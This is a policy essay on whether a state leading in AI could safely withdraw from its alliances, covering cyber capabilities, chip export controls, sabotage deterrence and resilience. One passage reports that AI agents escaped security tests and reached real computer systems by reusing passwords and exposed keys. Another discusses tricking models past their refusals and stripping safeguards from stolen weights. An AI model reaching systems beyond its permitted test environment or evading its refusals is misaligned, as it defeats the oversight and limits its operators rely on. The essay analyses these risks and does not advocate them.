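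AI could narrow or widen the gap between weak and strong states. Cheap drones and hacking tools let weak states do more damage, but that alone would not make them major powers. Cyber weapons are badly suited to deterrence. If a government explains how it would black out Chicago, American engineers can try to fix the flaw, but if it keeps its method secret, it will struggle to convince Washington that it has one. A nuclear missile is just as dangerous when everyone knows about it. Drones might do more for weak states by making invasion prohibitively expensive, though they would not stop American bombers and missiles.

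If AI did let every state defend itself, withdrawal would be much safer for the allies. Monteiro quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that in a world of many nuclear states the United States would be less able to coerce others but would also have less need to defend its friends.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. But to disarm Russia or China, the United States would need several such systems to work almost perfectly the first time, since one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. No American president could be sure from tests alone that they would.

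### A short, a long and a decisive lead

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue opponents across much of the world, but it would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. With a "strategic monopoly", it would not have to fear nuclear retaliation either. The American lead in late 2026 is much smaller than either advantage, because rivals can copy most new abilities within months.

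Powell's condition for preventive war gives a rough idea of why the size matters. Rearranged, it implies that war pays for a worried rival only if the fighting would destroy less than

*shift* / (1 + *shift*)

of what the two sides are fighting over, where *shift* is the change in the chance of winning that the rival expects. The shifts below are invented.

| Size of lead | What the leader could do | Expected shift | War pays if it destroys less than |
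| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short (months) | Gain small advantages that others soon copy | 0.05 | 5% |
| Long (years) | Defeat non-nuclear states cheaply | 0.3 | 23% |
| Decisive | Disarm nuclear-armed rivals | 0.8 | 44% |

A war between nuclear-armed states could destroy far more than 44 percent, so even the prospect of a decisive lead might not start one. Sabotage is much less destructive than war, which makes it tempting even when the lead is smaller.

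If the United States had only a short lead in AI, disengagement would mean what Monteiro had in mind. Former allies would lose some useful software but could replace much of it with open-weight models. American AI would add little to other governments' existing fears of American power.

With a long lead in AI, the United States might not need foreign bases to threaten a distant state. If it could shut down another country's electricity from Maryland, Iran would learn little about its own safety from American troops leaving the Gulf. Minor powers would find it even harder to be sure that the United States had really left, because they can count soldiers and airfields but cannot see whether hackers have stopped working. A long lead would also make intervention cheap, and since the Iraq war American governments have found cheap forms of force hard to resist.

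If the United States had a decisive lead in AI, disengagement would mean only that it chose not to use its control over everyone else. Other states would have to trust every future American government to make the same choice. Monteiro's 2011/12 article ends with the paradox that "unparalleled relative power requires unequaled self-restraint," which applies especially to this case.

Rivals would be most tempted to act before the lead became decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so fear of a rival's future power does not always lead to war. But rivals could not deter a state with a strategic monopoly in the way the United States could still deter a nuclear-armed China.

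A short lead could also grow quickly if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research, and calculate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. If a leader reached this point three months before its nearest rival, it would make progress in those months that would have taken 30 months at the old pace, and its systems would be far more capable than the rival's. A government that withdrew because its lead was short might soon have a long one, whether or not it had planned to use it.

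### Does distance still protect?

The United States is what Monteiro calls an offshore unipole. A continental unipole, with strong neighbours on its land borders, could not disengage from them and would probably fight in a larger share of the world's wars. Oceans still make an invasion of the United States almost impossible, but they offer little protection against cyberattacks. In this respect, AI may make the United States more like a continental power.

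Regional conflicts had harmed distant countries in this way before modern AI. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya to damage Ukrainian companies. It spread worldwide and hit the American drug maker Merck and the Danish shipping line Maersk. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. The United States had not promised to defend Ukraine, so withdrawing from its defence commitments would not have protected Merck. But if withdrawal led more rival neighbours to build weapons like NotPetya, such accidents would become more likely.

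AI has greatly reduced the work needed for a cyberattack. In April 2026 an AI model became the first to complete the British government's AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder simulated network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers had not planted a way in and that the network had passed a security design review. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

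The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. These models also cannot yet break some targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category.

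Actual attacks by AI agents also rose markedly from September, according to *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a November post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness and believed good security practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) added that the FBI had found criminals and state-sponsored groups using Artex, the most prominent of these hacking tools.

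Neither British finding is strong evidence about regional AI races. The institute tested American models and did not study which governments could build or use something similar. The NCSC counted attacks on organisations, many of them probably by criminals, and did not link the rise to any rivalry between neighbours. The number of attacks also rose while the United States still had its alliances. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but will probably make them faster and more efficient. A withdrawal might change what some governments want, and cheap AI would then help them pursue it.

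### Stolen models, escaped agents and pathogens

A leader can also lose control of its technology. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Its makers, whom the United States identified as North Korean, used a hacking method stolen from the American National Security Agency. Someone who stole the parameters of a leading AI model could remove its safeguards and use it to find many such methods.

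Companies can control a model better while they run it on their own computers. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. In practice, attempts are related, and OpenAI can watch for repeated ones and restrict the account. Nobody can do that for a model that a foreign government has stolen or downloaded.

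Withdrawal would give former allies a stronger motive to steal American models, particularly if they also lost legal access to them. It could also end the intelligence cooperation that helps catch thieves. But China and Russia have strong reasons to steal leading models whether or not American troops are in Germany, so better security at the AI companies would matter more than where the troops are.

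AI agents have also got out of American test environments without anyone stealing them. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real computer systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing passwords or keys left exposed. These accidents began at the leading state's own companies, so no change in its foreign policy would have prevented them.

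An escaped AI agent could be more dangerous if it crossed between two hostile neighbours. If an Indian test model got into a Pakistani military network, Pakistani officers might mistake it for the start of an attack. A trusted outsider could help both governments work out what had happened. That is a reason to keep a diplomatic channel and technical experts available, but such help does not require a defence pact or an airfield.

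Distance protects a country least against contagious disease. COVID-19 reached the United States within weeks of its discovery in China and killed more than a million Americans. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will help small groups design dangerous pathogens, and they think attackers would have a strong advantage because defences take long to produce.

Governments have less reason than terrorists to release a contagious pathogen, since it would soon infect their own people. A regional rivalry is more likely to cause an outbreak through an accident in a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak stayed local because anthrax rarely passes from person to person, but an engineered virus might spread further.

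American soldiers abroad provide little direct protection against these dangers. They may help indirectly where a guarantee stops two neighbours from starting a dangerous programme, as the American presence helped to stop South Korea's nuclear weapons programme. Otherwise, stolen models and pandemics are a much better reason to spend more on security and public health at home than to keep a division in Korea.

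### Leaving the troops' work but keeping the chips

A fully disengaged United States would have to stop caring which foreign states became strong in AI. Its companies could still trade, because Monteiro's disengagement concerns military commitments and the balance of power. They might sell chips to both India and Pakistan, speeding up a race between them that Washington no longer tried to restrain. Few American politicians would accept such sales if China were a buyer.

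A more likely policy is to bring troops home but keep controlling the export of chips and models. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips from factory to data centre and to have the chips report their location, so that smugglers cannot pass them to terrorists or small hostile states. Washington has a wider aim, and has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022.

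Denying a rival something it badly needs can provoke a war even when the supplier doesn't want one. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off most of its oil. Japanese leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet that might stop them. The case is only partly comparable, because the United States also had forces in the Philippines and was demanding that Japan leave China. Losing oil would also have soon left Japan's navy unable to sail, while a data centre without new chips falls behind slowly. More than four years of chip controls have not led to a war with China.

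Withdrawal would also make the controls harder to enforce. A Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-making machines, Japanese companies supply other essential equipment, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the best AI chips. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined American restrictions on exports to China. Governments that had lost American protection would have less reason to give up Chinese customers, and Taiwan might come under Chinese control. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making more AI chips in the United States partly because of the risk to Taiwan. New factories would secure the American supply but would not stop other countries from selling to China.

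### Guarantees in return for limits

The United States could instead keep protecting allies that agreed to limit their AI programmes. An ally might let inspectors see its largest data centres and promise not to develop certain cyber weapons, in return for a defence guarantee and access to American models. Washington made a similar bargain with South Korea over nuclear weapons, though it used threats as well as promises.

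A similar bargain over AI would be harder to arrange. South Korea lost little besides a possible source of bombs when it gave up its French reprocessing plant. A country that agreed not to train powerful models might also lose companies, tax revenue and scientific talent. It would have to trust Washington to keep supplying a substitute, and the three-week cut-off of June 2026 made that harder. The limits would also not cover the states that allies fear most, such as North Korea, which will not give up its programmes for an American guarantee.

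This policy would probably do more than withdrawal to prevent regional races among American allies. But it would not give the United States the peace that Monteiro promised, because American forces would still have to be ready to fight for every ally that signed.

### Agreements, and what middle powers have proposed

Rival states could agree to limit the most dangerous AI work without defending one another. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want many of the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

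Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out inspections. Such a system could examine a company's code on site and report only whether the company was breaking the rules, so that rivals learned nothing else about its work. Each government would first need to be sure that the system was honest and that nobody had tampered with it, which is hard to verify.

Middle powers have tried to get a say without waiting for Washington and Beijing. In August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian uses, so they can do little about targeting software or cyber weapons. In January 2026 Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together. He said Canada was working with other democracies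 so that it would not have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies.

In November 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues, who work on preventing superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), proposed a more ambitious plan. Middle powers would agree to try to deter any state from building superintelligence, including the United States and China. The middle powers could start the agreement without either country's consent.

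These proposals appeal to countries that fear abandonment, because several middle powers together have money, engineers and some control over the chip supply. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could slow almost anyone's AI programme if they acted together. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China or North Korea, and are unlikely to use that power against Washington while they are still protected. An American withdrawal would remove that restraint, so they might bargain more freely with the United States. It would also leave them more exposed to Chinese pressure, which might make them less able to bargain with China.

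### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a different restraint already exists. If one state comes close to superintelligence, its rivals face disaster whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this will hesitate to start such a project. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

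A rival could begin by spying on researchers' phones and messages. It might then secretly sabotage a training run, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or finally fire missiles at the data centre. Burying data centres would take years and cost enormous sums, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. To prevent misunderstandings, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

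Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect comparison for MAIM. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, while a state following MAIM has to attack first, based on its judgement of what a secret project might produce. This makes MAIM much closer to preventive war, with the same danger that a government will attack because of a mistaken suspicion.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence promising when combined with cooperation, but argues that sabotage would probably slow AI progress, not permanently stop it, and could lead to military escalation. It also warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very hard to cyberattack, because missiles would be the only way left to attack them.

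An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if a project gave its owner decisive power. A cyberattack on the project carries an expected loss of 2 from retaliation, while a missile strike carries an expected loss of 20 but works nine times out of ten. The value of either attack to the rival is 100 multiplied by the chance that the project is dangerous and by the chance that the attack works, minus the expected loss from the attack.

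| Chance that the project is dangerous | Chance that a cyberattack works | Value of a cyberattack | Value of a missile strike | Rival's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | +3 | −11 | Cyberattack |
| 10% | 5% | −1.5 | −11 | Neither |
| 30% | 50% | +13 | +7 | Cyberattack |
| 30% | 5% | −0.5 | +7 | Missile strike |

Better computer security prevents an attack when a rival thinks the leading state's AI project is fairly safe, but leads to a missile strike when the rival thinks it is dangerous. Protecting its models from theft can therefore expose the leading state to a strike, because the same precautions make sabotage harder. Inspections would help more, because they could lower the rival's estimate of the danger.

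### Which of these policies count as disengagement?

Under Monteiro's two conditions, any mixed strategy "limited either in its regional scope or in the means involved" still counts as dominance. He was thinking of alliances and bases, but a government that uses chips or sabotage to keep others weak is also trying to preserve the distribution of power.

| Policy | What the leader still does abroad | Meets Monteiro's conditions? | Who might still fight it |
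| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete withdrawal | Ordinary trade | Yes | No one outside its region, if others believe it |
| Troops home, chips controlled | Denies computing power to chosen states | No | States that cannot get chips |
| Guarantees for AI limits | Defends allies and inspects their data centres | No | Its allies' enemies |
| Verified agreement | Takes part in inspections | Only if it does not enforce the rules by force | Suspected cheats, if it does |
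| Threat of sabotage | Spies on AI projects and may attack them | No | States with advanced projects |

Applied this way, the theory predicts that states facing American chip controls or sabotage would keep arming against the United States even after its troops had left. Some might seek nuclear weapons to protect their data centres. The danger of war would be greatest with minor powers, whose projects the United States could attack at little risk. It would have to be more careful with China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But denying a state chips threatens it much less than preparing to invade it, so the prediction of continued conflict is more convincing for cyberattacks and trade disputes than for wars.

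AI also exposes a gap in Monteiro's two conditions, which cover only what the unipole does abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a proposal by a congressional commission on China for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. The United States could end every alliance, close every foreign base and still carry out this project at home. It would meet both conditions, yet China would have more reason to fear it than when it had marines in Okinawa. To disengage safely, a state that leads in AI would also need some way to reassure others about what it was building within its borders.

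Under Monteiro's definition, a disengaged state can still sign a treaty, admit inspectors and publish safety tests, provided that it does not promise to fight for anyone. Such reassurance would be difficult for a country that had left every international arrangement. A leader that withdrew its military completely but allowed inspections of its own largest AI projects would therefore come closer to a safe exit than one that only withdrew.

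### If people and institutions set the pace

For these reasons, AI could change the military balance quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving fast, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Two of them developed this view in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

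An army that receives a better AI model still has to buy equipment, retrain its officers, rewrite its plans and decide when to trust it. If this takes years, a leader whose models are a few months ahead may gain no usable military advantage before its rivals catch up. Neighbours would have less reason to start a preventive war, and abandoned allies would have more time to prepare. A decisive lead would also be less likely, because new weapons would need factories and testing.

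Kapoor and colleagues particularly doubt forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the tests with newer models, and the result could change quickly. If it does, the assumption that a short lead will stay short becomes much weaker.

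They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences. They regard resilience, the ability to limit the harm from an attack and recover from it, as the most neglected of these. For example, a resilient hospital can treat patients while its computers are down, and a resilient country can detect a new virus and produce a vaccine quickly.

This approach suits a state that wants to withdraw. Backup power stations and vaccine factories threaten nobody, so they give other governments no reason to arm. They protect against criminals, escaped agents and foreign armies, even when the attacker is unknown. The United States could also keep publishing software fixes and vaccine research, which would help former allies without committing it to fight for them.

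A state that leads in AI is still far from being able to disengage safely. AI is spreading through American power, water and transport systems faster than their operators can protect them, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). After GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the UK's hardest cyber test, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that they must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

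The slowness of organisations can also help attackers. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI much more freely than defenders. A hacker can try again if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a mistake by a hospital's defensive agent may shut down wards. If institutions are the bottleneck, as Kapoor and colleagues believe, they may slow defence more than attack. Armies at war also change faster than most organisations. Ukraine and Russia went from using a few small drones to millions within about three years.

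Resilience at home would not stop an invasion of Taiwan or Estonia, so it protects the departing state much better than the states it leaves behind. The slower pace that Kapoor and colleagues expect would help those states only if they used the time. A government that announced its departure several years ahead and helped its allies strengthen their defences and networks would leave them far safer than one that withdrew its soldiers and its AI models in the same month.
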